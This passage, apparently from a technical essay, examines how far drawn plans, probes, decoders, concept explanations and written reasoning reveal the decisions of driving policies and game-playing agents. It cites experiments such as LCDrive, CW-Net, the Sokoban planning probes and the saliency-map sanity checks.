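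A second network, the decoder, turns the same latent state into a bird's-eye picture of the road and lane markings, with the route as a blue line, other road users as green boxes and the car itself as a red box. The decoder learns by comparing its pictures with correct ones, which are needed only during training. In CARLA, a program can draw the correct pictures because the simulator contains the map and every vehicle's position. On real roads, drawing them would require the same boxes and maps as the perception part of a decomposed pipeline.

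The picture shows the scene as the latent state represents it, but doesn't show the car's planned path. The blue line only repeats the route from the input. If the car is behind a slower one, the picture could look the same whether the policy is about to pass or wait.

Over 10,000 frames, the decoded pictures differed from the correct ones by an average of 0.032 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen, Li and Tomizuka describe this as high accuracy, but the average is a poor measure of how well individual vehicles are decoded. If a vehicle covers 30 of the picture's 4,096 pixels, leaving it out adds at most 0.007 to the error for that frame.

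The pictures of two collisions are more informative. In one, the decoded picture didn't show the vehicle that the car hit at an intersection. In the other, a vehicle was partly in the car's lane, but the picture placed that vehicle in its own lane. These errors plausibly explain the crashes, because the policy gets all its information from the latent state. However, a vehicle can be missing from the picture because the decoder failed to draw it, even though the latent state contained it. One could look for such cases by checking whether the car ever brakes for vehicles that the pictures leave out.

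A version trained without the correct pictures also drove much better than the standard algorithms it was compared with, so good driving did not depend on the decoder. In their conclusion, Chen, Li and Tomizuka concede that their framework "does not provide any intuition about how it makes the decisions".

A decoder can show something closer to a plan if it also decodes predicted future states. *Model-Based Imitation Learning for Urban Driving* (Hu, Corrado and colleagues, 2022) does this with a system called MILE. MILE's policy chooses an action for the current latent state, a learned model predicts the next state, and the two steps repeat from that predicted state. Decoding each state produces a short video of what the policy would do if traffic moved as the model predicts.

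The film of the model's imagined future is a good forecast of the driving to the extent that the model predicts traffic well, because the same policy chooses both the real and the imagined actions. MILE could even drive for a while on imagined actions alone, for example through a roundabout. In ordinary driving, though, the policy chooses its next action from the current state, and would choose the same one if nobody produced the film.

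MILE was trained on 32 hours of simulated driving data, which included the driver's action and a labelled bird's-eye image for each moment. The driver was an agent trained by reinforcement learning with access to privileged information, much like DriveZero's teacher.

### Fitting a probe to a finished network

A probe is a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The network stays frozen, so the probe cannot change how the network drives. To train a probe, researchers need scenes labeled with the correct value of that quantity and access to the network's activations.

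Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) used a probe on ForeDrive, a driving system trained purely by imitation. ForeDrive predicts image features for one, two, three and four seconds ahead from one front-camera image. Its planner combines these with the current features and outputs a four-second path. Because ForeDrive already outputs a plan, they used the probe only to find out how much the predicted features reveal about the path a human would drive.

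The probe was a network with two layers. Wang and colleagues trained a separate copy for each of four sets of features, using about 20,000 scenes, and tested it on about 4,000 others:

| What the probe received | Average distance from the human path |
|---|---|
| ForeDrive's predicted features | 1.55 m |
| Predicted features from a version that matched future images more closely | 1.83 m |
| Features of the actual future images | 2.10 m |
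| Features of the current image | 2.31 m |

In the third row, the probe surprisingly did worse with the future images than with predictions made from a single image. The human was driving the car that carried the camera, so the future images contain strong clues about where it went. The probe's score must therefore depend partly on how easily a small network can extract the information, so a poor score would not show that the information is missing.

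The probe's targets were human paths, so it did not test whether the features reveal what ForeDrive is about to do. Testing that requires targets taken from the policy's own later behaviour. For a reward-trained policy, simulator rollouts can supply them without human labels.

### Information that is present but not used

Suppose a layer produces two numbers, 3 and 5, and the steering command is 0.1 times the first. If the second number tracks the speed of the slower car ahead, a probe can read that speed perfectly, but changing the 5 to 50 would not affect the steering.

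Let g be a list of the policy's activations. A simple probe computes w · g, a weighted sum of them. If the policy's output is also a weighted sum, u · g, then adding w to the activations changes the output by u · w, which is zero if u and w are perpendicular. A real policy is more complicated and has no single u, so the only way to find out how adding w affects its output is to test it.

Wang and colleagues write that their probe "does not prove that the planner must rely on these latents" (the predicted features). They also changed these features in a simpler version of ForeDrive and measured its driving score on Navtest.

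One of these changes neatly separates the two kinds of information. When they shuffled the features for the four future moments, the probe's error rose from 1.55 to 2.52 metres, so the order of the features clearly carries information about the path. The same shuffle left the planner's score at 89.4 out of 100, and none of the component scores changed either. The planner seems to make little use of the order. (Individual plans may still have changed in ways that cancelled out in the averages.)

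The planner does use the features in other ways. Its score fell to 88.0 when they were set to zero and to 87.0 when they came from a different scene, so in this case wrong information about the future was more harmful than none.

### Proposals before the final path

Some driving networks produce intermediate steps before their final plan, as language models do when they reason in text. Tan, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, replaced the text with hidden tokens. Tokens are the units in which such a model produces its output. Their system, LCDrive, uses two kinds:

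- An action token stands for a small movement over a tenth of a second, chosen from a list of 1,024.
- A world token summarizes where nearby road users would be, relative to the car, if it followed the proposed movements.

LCDrive alternates between ten action tokens and two world tokens for each second of a proposal. It makes two five-second proposals, which take 120 tokens in total, and then outputs a final 6.4-second path.

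A program can easily draw the proposals, because they use the same list of movements as the final path. But Tan and colleagues acknowledge that LCDrive has no easy way to make the world tokens readable to a person. For their illustrations, they used a version that received the true future positions of other road users, so the traffic shown comes from the recordings and may differ from what LCDrive would have predicted.

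LCDrive depends on labels throughout its training. It first learns to imitate human paths, then learns the format of the proposals from an earlier version of itself and from labelled boxes around other road users. The last stage is reinforcement learning, where the reward is the negative of the average distance between the final path and the human one. CarPlanner's reward also uses human paths.

To see how the proposals relate to the final path, Tan and colleagues measured average distances over five seconds, again using the version that received the true positions:

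| Distance | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Between the two proposals | 0.412 m | 0.353 m |
| From the final path to the nearer proposal | 0.614 m | 0.581 m |
| From the proposals to the human path, on average | 0.976 m | 0.961 m |
| From the final path to the human path | 0.784 m | 0.749 m |

The LCDrive paper concludes that the model actively uses its proposals and that reinforcement learning strengthens the connection between them and the final path. The distances between the paths fit this conclusion but don't establish it. One network produced both proposals and the final path for the same scene, so all three would probably be similar even if the proposals had no influence on the final path. Reinforcement learning also brought the two proposals 14 per cent closer to each other, but brought the final path only 5 per cent closer to the nearer proposal.

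The final path is further from the nearer proposal than the two proposals are from each other, so it is also not a lightly edited copy of either. Tan and colleagues point out that the final path is closer to a proposal than the proposals are to the human path. But they used the nearer proposal for the first distance and the average of both for the second, which favours that result.

The comparison between separately trained models is better evidence that the hidden tokens help. Among models that had to predict the traffic themselves, the average distance from the human path over 6.4 seconds was 1.76 metres without hidden tokens and 1.67 with them. Reinforcement learning reduced the distance for the model with hidden tokens to 1.63. The benefit could still come mostly from learning to predict traffic rather than from the proposals. One could test this by replacing a proposal to pass the slower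 car with one to wait behind it, and checking whether the final path changes to match.

### Changing a plan inside a network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) made this kind of change in an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

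The agent learned from reward alone. It earned 10 points for completing a level and one for each box pushed onto a target. It lost one point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. Like Gigaflow, it outputs one move at a time and has no planning module. Its network has three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the 8-by-8 board. The network updates these numbers three times per move and carries them over to the next move.

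Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent might store a plan square by square. For each square, they asked which direction the agent would next step onto it from and which direction it would next push a box off it. Each answer could be up, down, left, right or never. They took the correct answers from the agent's later moves in 3,000 recorded games, so nobody had to label the data by hand.

Their probe reads the 32 numbers for one square, g, and scores each answer k as wₖ · g, where wₖ is a list of 32 learned weights. It picks the answer with the highest score. Because the probe has only 160 weights in total and gets no input from the other squares, it can hardly compute a plan by itself.

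Most squares have the answer "never", so a probe that always gave this answer would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the probe finds most of the squares with a given answer and is usually right when it gives that answer. For box pushes, probes on the second layer's activations scored 0.91 to 0.93 for the four directions. A probe that received the square's contents on the board scored zero for three directions and 0.31 for the other.

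That comparison gives the probe reading activations an advantage, because a single square of the board contains almost no information about its surroundings. But when both probes received a three-by-three patch, the probe reading the board still reached only about 0.4, compared with 0.93 to 0.94 for the probe reading activations.

The decoded plan also came to match the agent's later behaviour more closely when the agent was forced to stand still for five moves, which gave it time to update its activations 15 times. A plan read too early may therefore show a route that the agent is about to abandon.

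**Altering it.** The next experiment tested whether the agent uses what the probe reads. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally takes the short route. In some levels the choice was about the agent's own path, and in others about the path of a box. They then edited the activations for particular squares:

g′ = g + wₖ

They added the weights for "never" on the short route and, at the start of the long route, the weights for the direction that leads along it. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated this with random weights of similar size. They designed 25 levels of each type, then rotated and mirrored them to get 200 per type.

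| Layer edited | Agent's path: probe weights | Agent's path: random weights | Box's path: probe weights | Box's path: random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights worked surprisingly often, though the results varied widely between random sets. Apparently, disturbing the squares on the short route is sometimes enough to make the agent avoid it. The probe's weights worked far more often, especially in the third layer. An edit counted as a success only if the agent still solved the puzzle, so the successes cannot be due to edits that broke its play. These results are strong evidence that the decoded plan influences the agent's behaviour.

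Information that can be read from a layer may still have little influence on what the agent does. A further test used 200 levels that the agent normally fails because it pushes a box into the entrance of a corridor it needs to enter. Some edits enabled it to solve them. In the second layer, however, editing the box's direction worked no better than using random weights, even though box directions were easiest to read there. Editing the agent's own direction in the same layer worked well.

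Bush and colleagues also used probes to predict the agent's moves up to ten steps ahead. Probes given all of a layer's activations did only slightly better than probes given the board. The agent seems to store a map of what will happen on each square rather than an ordered list of moves. Researchers who had looked only for a list could have concluded that the agent had no plan.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found a plan in a Sokoban network that affected its behaviour and predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then worked out part of how a Sokoban network computes its plan. In that network, certain activations each stand for one direction, and a high value on a square means that a box there will be pushed that way. The network's weights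 extend these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase its last steps, so that another path can replace it.

This explains how one plan replaces another, which a probe alone does not. But Sokoban is a small and fully predictable world, and Bush and colleagues leave open whether agents in general learn to plan this way.

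### What the same experiment would need in driving

A driving version could use a policy that outputs single actions and a simulator that can restart from the same moment. Researchers could divide the ground around the car into one-metre squares. For each square, they would ask whether the car will drive over it in the next four seconds and in which direction it will leave it. As in Sokoban, they would get the answers from how the policy itself drives.

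A researcher would have to guess which features to look for, or use a method such as a sparse autoencoder, which searches for features without being given a list. Timing would matter more than in Sokoban, where boxes stay put until the agent pushes them, because a square occupied by another car now may be free two seconds later. Many driving networks also have no separate set of activations for each patch of ground. A probe on such a network would have to read a whole layer, which requires many more weights and makes the probe more likely to compute a path itself instead of reading the network's plan.

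The comparison probe would need all the inputs the policy receives, including the route and the car's speed. Since the route waypoints alone can reveal a right turn, a better test would use a choice that the route doesn't determine, such as whether to pass a slower car or stay behind it.

To test the edit, researchers would need scenes in which both options are safe and the policy reliably chooses one. They would add the probe's weights for the other option to the policy's internal state and let the car drive on. The edit should count as a success only if the car completes the manoeuvre and the rest of the route without a collision. Otherwise, a mere swerve to the left could count as a decision to pass. Researchers would again repeat the test with random weights of the same size to measure how often any disturbance of that size succeeds.

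The scenes would also take more work to build. Bush and colleagues got eight versions of each level by rotating and mirroring it, but a mirrored street has traffic on the wrong side of the road.

In a policy without memory, such as OpenGigaflow's, an edit would disappear when the network processed its next input, so researchers would have to repeat it at every step until the car had finished passing.

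## What does a drawn plan reveal about the policy's reasons?

Probing a network requires access to its activations, but passengers, safety drivers and most readers of research papers see only the drawn plan. They can learn quite a lot from it about what the car will do, but very little about why.

A drawn plan shows the car's direction and, if its points are future positions, its planned speed. A series of plans can show a change of course, such as a move from behind a slower car to alongside it. Some plans are visibly bad, whatever caused them. A path over the pavement is unsafe, and taking a corner with a radius of six metres at 15 metres per second is impossible because it would need a sideways acceleration of 37.5 metres per second squared, nearly four times gravity. Plans drawn at successive stages of training can show progress, as GPM's did when they stopped pointing in all directions.

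### What the picture leaves out

A drawn plan usually omits the alternatives. ZTRS chooses one of 16,384 paths, and a picture of the chosen path does not show whether the second-best path was almost identical or passed a slower car on the other side. A developer could draw the ten best paths, but that would not help much with GPM, which produces only one new plan at a time and compares it with what remains of the previous plan.

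The drawn plan also doesn't show the probability the policy assigned to it. The line is the same whether the policy assigned 51 per cent to waiting and 49 per cent to passing, or 99 per cent and 1 per cent.

A drawn plan can make a network's uncertainty look like caution. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) found that nearly all leading methods in the CARLA simulator slowed down partly by averaging the waypoints of different possible futures. Suppose half of the drivers in similar recorded scenes continued at eight metres per second and half stopped. A network that averages them plans to drive at four. A viewer would see a car slowing down carefully, although none of the drivers did that.

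A drawn plan applies to one scene. It does not show which cue in that scene affected the plan, or what the policy would do if that cue were missing.

### Two policies at a red light

Suppose policy A brakes at red lights because the light is red, while policy B ignores traffic lights and brakes because the car ahead has stopped. In 95 per cent of the red-light scenes in a test set, there is a stopped car ahead, so both policies plan to stop behind it and their drawn plans can be identical. Policy B's plan continues across the stop line only in the remaining 5 per cent.

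If someone looks at ten random pictures of red-light scenes, the probability that at least one has no car ahead is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

There is a 60 per cent chance that policy B's plans all look right. The viewer would need 59 pictures for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one telling case, or 299 if 99 per cent of the scenes contained a car ahead.

Average scores can also hide the problem. If one test scene in ten has a red light, policy B makes this mistake in only 0.5 per cent of all scenes.

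A drawn plan exposes a shortcut only in scenes where the shortcut leads to a bad plan. For example, a policy may have learned to stop at red lights because the car ahead stops. Testing it at a red light with an empty lane would reveal this much faster than waiting for such a scene to turn up, but someone first has to suspect that the car ahead might be the cue.

### Good scores without a camera

Real planners have relied on shortcuts too. Zhai and colleagues (2023) and Li and colleagues (2024) showed that a car's own past motion can be enough to score highly on open-loop driving benchmarks, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

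Open-loop tests compare plans with the human driver's path, which is often easy to guess. A car that has been going straight at ten metres per second will usually be about 30 metres further on after three seconds, and a network can predict that without an image. Its plan will also look good when drawn on the road, because the human driver was following the lane and the network has extended the human's motion. A viewer could easily conclude that the network had detected the lane.

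Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested this with language models that can process images. They trained versions of the same model on about 50,000 driving scenes, giving each version different information. "Motion and route" in the table means the car's current state, its past positions and its navigation goal, all given as text. The scores are out of 100 and cover three seconds.

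| What the model received | Did it write reasoning first? | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, motion and route | Yes | 92.6 | 92.4 | 2.15% |
| Images, motion and route | No | 92.6 | 92.6 | 2.55% |
| Motion and route only | No | 92.9 | 92.5 | 2.45% |
| Images only | Yes | 54.6 | 79.2 | 6.58% |

The model without images planned paths that were on average only 32 centimetres from the human driver's. Images and reasoning may have prevented a few collisions, but they made no visible difference to the overall scores. Three seconds is a short time and the other road users did not react to the car, so the closed-loop result is less alarming than it looks. A model without images could not drive through a town, but its plans for the next three seconds would look reasonable in most visual inspections.

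### Copied speed and target points

KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), an open recipe for training a camera-based policy, describes two shortcuts that are common enough to have names and tries to prevent both. The policy imitates about 1,800 hours of recorded driving. Its inputs are front-camera images, the car's speed and, optionally, three target points on the route, 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead.

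**The copycat problem** comes from giving the network the car's current speed as an input. Drivers in the recorded data keep roughly the same speed most of the time, so the network can get most of its answers right by repeating the current speed. Such a policy's plans look perfect in the many scenes where nobody brakes, but when the car ahead starts to brake, it keeps planning at the old speed and brakes too late.

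**Target-point bias** is a policy's tendency to steer towards the target points on its route, even when they lie off the road. The target points nearly always lie where the human driver went, so steering towards them is easier to learn than finding the road in the image. Jaeger and colleagues found this bias in nearly all leading methods on CARLA. They also found that it helped those methods return to the lane after drifting, so a shortcut can raise closed-loop scores. GPM's plans may have relied on a similar cue, since the policy received waypoints along its route.

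KE:SAI's main remedy is to withhold the easy inputs until the network has learned to do without them. Training has three stages:

1. The image network learns to map the scene from above and to detect objects, which requires labels.
2. A planner is added that receives the car's speed but no target points, so it has to learn from the scene where a car can go.
3. The planner receives target points too, while the image network stays fixed.

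Even in the last stage, the training program drops each of the three target points with 91 per cent probability. All three are missing from about 75 per cent (0.91³) of the examples, so the planner can't depend on them.

Without target points, the planner's inputs don't indicate which way a driver wanted to go at a fork, so it could average the two paths. KE:SAI uses a diffusion planner to prevent this, which turns random numbers into a path and can learn both options separately.

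The policy also receives an image from one second earlier, so it can detect whether the gap to the car ahead is shrinking. With a single image, it could infer motion only from its own car's speed. However, two images also show how fast its own car is moving, so the extra image doesn't rule out copying.

KE:SAI reports that introducing target points late worked better than providing them from the start, with the same amount of computation. This result shows that the recipe improves driving, but it is only indirect evidence that the policy relies less on shortcuts. Nguyen's (2025) thesis instead changes the network's architecture to remove the target-point shortcut.

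Closed-loop reward training should make the copycat problem less severe, because a policy that copies its own speed hits the braking car and loses reward. It should do less to discourage following target points, which can still earn plenty of reward.

### An explanation built into the planner

The plan doesn't show which cue mattered, but the system could be designed to name it. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes CW-Net, which does this. Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional tested it on a real car. By the time *Nature* published the study in September 2026, the team had also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas, according to *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026).

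Motional's experimental planner receives a list of detected objects and generates 146 candidate paths. A network combines each path i with the scene to produce a list of numbers, zᵢ. A final layer turns these numbers into a score for how human-like the path is, and the car follows the path with the highest score. The planner learned this scoring from 80 hours of human driving.

CW-Net replaces the final layer with two new parts. The first, C, turns zᵢ into values for eight or ten named concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second, R′, calculates the score from those values alone:

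score of path i = R′(C(zᵢ))

C learns from scenes labelled with the concepts. R′ learns to choose the same path as the original planner, and the rest of the network stays fixed. In simulation, CW-Net's driving performance differed from the original planner's by less than 1 per cent on every measure.

The concept values determine which path the car chooses, because R′ receives no other input, and in that sense the explanation is faithful by design. Tomov makes the stronger claim that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it and the car can report which one. That also requires the concepts' names to match what their values represent, and often they did not. When CW-Net reported "close to another vehicle" on test data, it was right only 10 per cent of the time. Average precision across the concepts was 23 per cent.

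Kenny and colleagues argue that such errors are useful because they reveal what the planner fails to distinguish. That is reasonable for an engineer who knows the error rates, but a passenger who reads "close to another vehicle" would probably believe it. The planner also has to rank 146 paths using ten values, so many paths must fit the same description. The choice among those paths probably depends on small differences between the values, which the names don't explain.

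**Three surprising stops.** The road tests show how such explanations can help:

- The car kept stopping near a passenger pick-up area, and the safety driver blamed the area. The display pointed to nearby parked cars instead. When the driver moved the car away from them, it started driving again.
- The car stopped beside a traffic cone, while the display indicated a stopped vehicle ahead. There was no such vehicle, but the car stopped at the same place after the researchers removed the cone.
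- The car stopped reliably for a cyclist, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1 per cent. The planner had in fact chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate rule-based system had stopped the car.

The cone case shows that an explanation can be faithful and still false about the road. The parked-car case used a different version of CW-Net, in which the concept display ran alongside the original planner and did not influence it. The claim that explanations are faithful by design therefore does not apply to that case, though moving the parked car did support the explanation.

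In the cyclist case, the drawn plan might have been just as informative as the concept. The dashboard showed both the planner's chosen path and the detected objects, so a viewer could in principle have seen the path run into the cyclist.

To test whether the explanations helped other people, Kenny and colleagues showed videos of the three events to 120 people online. Half received CW-Net's explanation, and half were told only that the car had learned from human drivers. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the safety driver's original, mistaken belief. The average rating was 3.4 with CW-Net's explanation and 5.5 without it.

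So the explanations made people doubt a wrong belief, but in this test they did not have to predict what the car would do next. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that CW-Net improved such predictions in larger online studies, which used situations recorded in Las Vegas.

The online test originally had a fourth event, in which the car braked for no visible reason and CW-Net again indicated a stopped vehicle. Kenny and colleagues left this event out after finding that a fault in the component that generates candidate paths had caused the braking. CW-Net can explain a choice among the candidates, but not why the candidates are bad. The incorrect explanation had still shifted participants' ratings significantly.

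### Written reasons

Language models can produce more natural explanations, but some have no access to the policy's reasons. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a language model to decide when a reward-trained car should give an explanation. The model receives the passenger's request, a short description of the manoeuvre and a summary of the scene, including the colour of the next traffic light and the distance to the car ahead. These inputs would be identical for policies A and B when stopped behind the same car at the same red light, so an explanation based on them could not distinguish between the two policies.

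Vision-language-action models seem more promising, because one model writes the reasoning and then produces the path. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested whether the reasoning and the path agree. They took scenes in which a model's text described an upcoming move to the left or right and checked which side the path ended on.

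They also rewrote the stated decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and measured how far the path moved. From this they subtracted the movement caused by a mere paraphrase. These are the results on a shared set of real driving scenes:

| Model | Path ended on the stated side | Average path change after rewriting the decision | Average path change with blank camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
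| AutoVLA | 66 of 74 | 0.26 m | 2.58 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

AutoVLA's text agreed with its path most often, but changing the text affected its path least. Deleting the text moved the path by 0.67 metres, more than reversing the text's meaning did. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, so the text and the path may agree because both follow that instruction. Their agreement is therefore poor evidence that the text describes what caused the path.

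The two Alpamayo models showed the opposite pattern. Their text had more influence, but the stated direction matched the path about as often as it would by chance. The test may exaggerate the mismatch, because Alpamayo's text often describes small movements within a lane, which are harder to classify than full turns. If the road bends left, for example, a car that moves slightly right within its lane still ends up to the left of where it started.

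Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and driving are weakly coupled, partly because rewriting the text changed the path far less than blanking the cameras. That is a demanding comparison, since blanking the cameras removes nearly all information about the road. For Alpamayo-1.5, rewriting one sentence still moved the end of the path by about two metres, more than half the width of a typical lane.

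*VLADriveBench* (2026) found a stronger connection between the text and the same model's speed. Text that called for braking made Alpamayo-1.5 plan to go slower, and text that called for acceleration made it plan to go faster. In one closed-loop test, the vehicle travelled 20 metres less in 5.9 seconds when text about a car was inserted. The text can therefore influence the driving, but this doesn't show that the reasons the model normally writes are the ones that matter most.

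Better training may bring words and actions closer together, depending on what the reward measures. *VLADriveBench* found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo-R1 than in Alpamayo-1.5, and attributes the improvement to reinforcement learning. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports that rewarding only the quality of the reasoning improved the reasoning score, but made the paths less accurate and less consistent with the text. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) found that the models best at predicting paths were among those most likely to give justifications that did not fit their actions. A method that trained for consistency reduced this problem, but lowered path accuracy by about 5 per cent.

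### When knowing what the car will do is enough

Some uses of a drawn plan don't require the policy's reasons. If a plan shows hard braking, the car can warn its passenger to hold on. A safety program can reject a path that crosses the pavement, regardless of why the network produced it. Motional's rule-based system protected the cyclist this way. A program with access to the traffic light's colour could also stop policy B from driving through a red light.

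Such a check needs a plan that reaches far enough ahead. A car travelling at eight metres per second needs 16 metres to stop if it brakes at a comfortable two metres per second squared. A four-second plan first reaches the stop line when the car is 32 metres away, so the program has two seconds to intervene before the car must brake. A one-second plan first reaches the line when the car is only eight metres away, and stopping in that distance requires twice the braking force, with no time to spare. The program also needs correct information about the scene, and for a copycat policy it has to predict that the car ahead will slow down.

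A policy's reasons matter more when predicting how it will behave in places where it hasn't been tested. Suppose a company moves policy B to a quieter town, where only 50 per cent of the red lights have a car waiting. Without a safety check, policy B would drive through the other 50 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in the first town.

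## How reliable is judging interpretability by inspection?

Zhang and colleagues call GPM's plans "interpretable and meaningful" and support this with pictures of a few of them. Most people would probably agree that the plans shown make sense, but the conclusion is about a policy that generates 20 plans for every second of driving.

### What five sensible plans can show

The printed drive shows ten moments but only five distinct plans, because the car keeps some plans for several steps. Suppose all five are readable. If a fraction p of all GPM's plans were unreadable and these five were a random sample, the chance of seeing no unreadable plan would be (1 − p)⁵. At 95 per cent confidence, the largest p that is still compatible with the pictures is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

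p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45

Up to 45 per cent of GPM's plans could be unreadable. Treating the ten moments as ten plans would lower this limit to 26 per cent, but it would count some plans more than once. Lowering the limit below 10 per cent would require 29 independent plans, all readable.

Plans from a single drive aren't independent, because they share the same street, traffic and few seconds. If that stretch of road was easy, all five plans benefited. A common rough correction divides the sample size n by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the plans. If ρ is 0.5, the five plans count as about 1.7 independent ones, and the limit rises to 83 per cent.

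Selection is harder to correct for, because the correction depends on how somebody chose the pictures. Zhang and colleagues do not explain in the caption how they chose the drive. If only half of GPM's plans were readable, about one drive in 32 would still show five readable plans out of five, and somebody who looked through 100 drives would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one such drive. There is no sign that Zhang and colleagues searched like this, but researchers often print a good example, which shows only that good plans occur. They could have avoided the problem by picking several drives at random before looking at any.

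### What would have counted as failure?

These calculations work only if someone can tell which plans are unreadable, and the paper gives no criterion for deciding. Zhang and colleagues interpret both the shorter plans at one stage of training and the longer plans at the next as progress. Both interpretations may be right, but if they are, no change in length could count as evidence against the claim.

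Researchers could make a claim of interpretability testable by predicting a result in advance. For example, they could predict that people who see only the plan will correctly say whether the car is about to go left, right or straight on in at least 90 per cent of cases.

Descriptions of purpose are even harder to contradict. If the car in the printed drive had stayed behind the other car instead of passing it, a viewer could have said it was keeping a safe distance.

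### Viewers supply the purpose

People readily explain a car's movements by its goals. For *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues asked 54 people to watch short driving scenes and explain what one of the vehicles did. Another 382 people rated the explanations, and preferred those that gave a purpose over those that described how things could have gone differently. The more an explanation seemed to be about purpose, the better and more trustworthy they tended to find it. People referred to mental states just as readily for automated vehicles as for human drivers.

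GPM's pictures make it easy to read intentions into the plotted lines, because their background is a sharp overhead view that the policy never received. For example, a line that bends around a slower car looks like an intention to pass it.

Attributing a purpose also implies predictions about other situations. As Gyevnar and colleagues point out, someone who intends to drive home will take another road if the usual one is closed. A viewer who believes that GPM intends to pass slow vehicles will expect it to pass a tractor on a wider road. If the policy moved sideways for some other reason, it may not pass the tractor. Viewers reasonably attribute purposes, because purposes often predict what human drivers will do, but a high rating for an explanation does not show that the explanation is true.

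The people who judged GPM's pictures had also designed the system. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that experts can greatly overestimate how well they understand explanation methods they helped create.

### Saliency maps from scrambled networks

Researchers had already run into this problem with saliency maps, which are heat maps that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's output. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the output would change if a given pixel changed slightly.

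Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. By the end, the networks had lost everything they had learned, so a map that explained the original network should have changed a great deal.

The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, but two other methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps however much of the network was random.

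Another method, which multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value, gave a more confusing result. Its positive and negative values lost nearly all correlation with the original map as soon as the top layers were randomized, but in the map of a bird, the bird was still visible. To see why, suppose a background pixel has the value 0 and a pixel on the bird has the value 0.8. The background pixel's product is 0 whatever the gradient is. If the gradient at the bird's pixel changes from 3 to −2, the product changes from 2.4 to −1.6, and both values stand out against the background.

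Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorized more than 95 per cent of the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognize it. Even an edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures that looked very similar to some of the saliency maps.

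The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing the random-weights test as a necessary condition for even the simplest explanation method. A saliency map that passes may still be incorrect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The paper recommends testing each explanation against a stated alternative and reporting the uncertainty.

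### Explanations of game-playing agents

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, studied saliency maps of agents trained by reinforcement learning, which makes their work closer to GPM. They collected 46 claims about such agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of the claims came with a further experiment. Some of the 46 could hardly have been tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

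They then tested three explanations of their own, using versions of two Atari games in which they could change the state of the game.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a tunnel through the bricks lets the ball reach the top rows. Saliency maps highlighted the tunnel strongly, which fits the popular explanation that agents learn to aim at tunnels. But when Atrey and colleagues shifted the bricks and tunnel sideways, the highlighting became weaker on the left and stronger on the right. Because the highlighting depended on the tunnel's position, it was poor evidence that the agent had learned to recognize tunnels in general.

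In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own figure. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed number, such as by freezing it or making it count down. The agent earned less reward, typically because it died early, but the highlighting followed almost the same pattern as before. The maps therefore revealed little about how well the agent was playing.

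Watching Amidar gave the impression that the maps highlighted enemies more when they were close to the player. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and highlighting ranged from −0.30 to 0.12 across the five enemies. Moving the enemies closer or further away had almost no effect on the highlighting.

### How far this applies to plans

A saliency map attributes a network's output to parts of its input. A plan is an output, so it can't be independent of the network's weights the way some saliency maps were. The direction of GPM's plans changed as the network learned, so it passes a version of the random-weights test.

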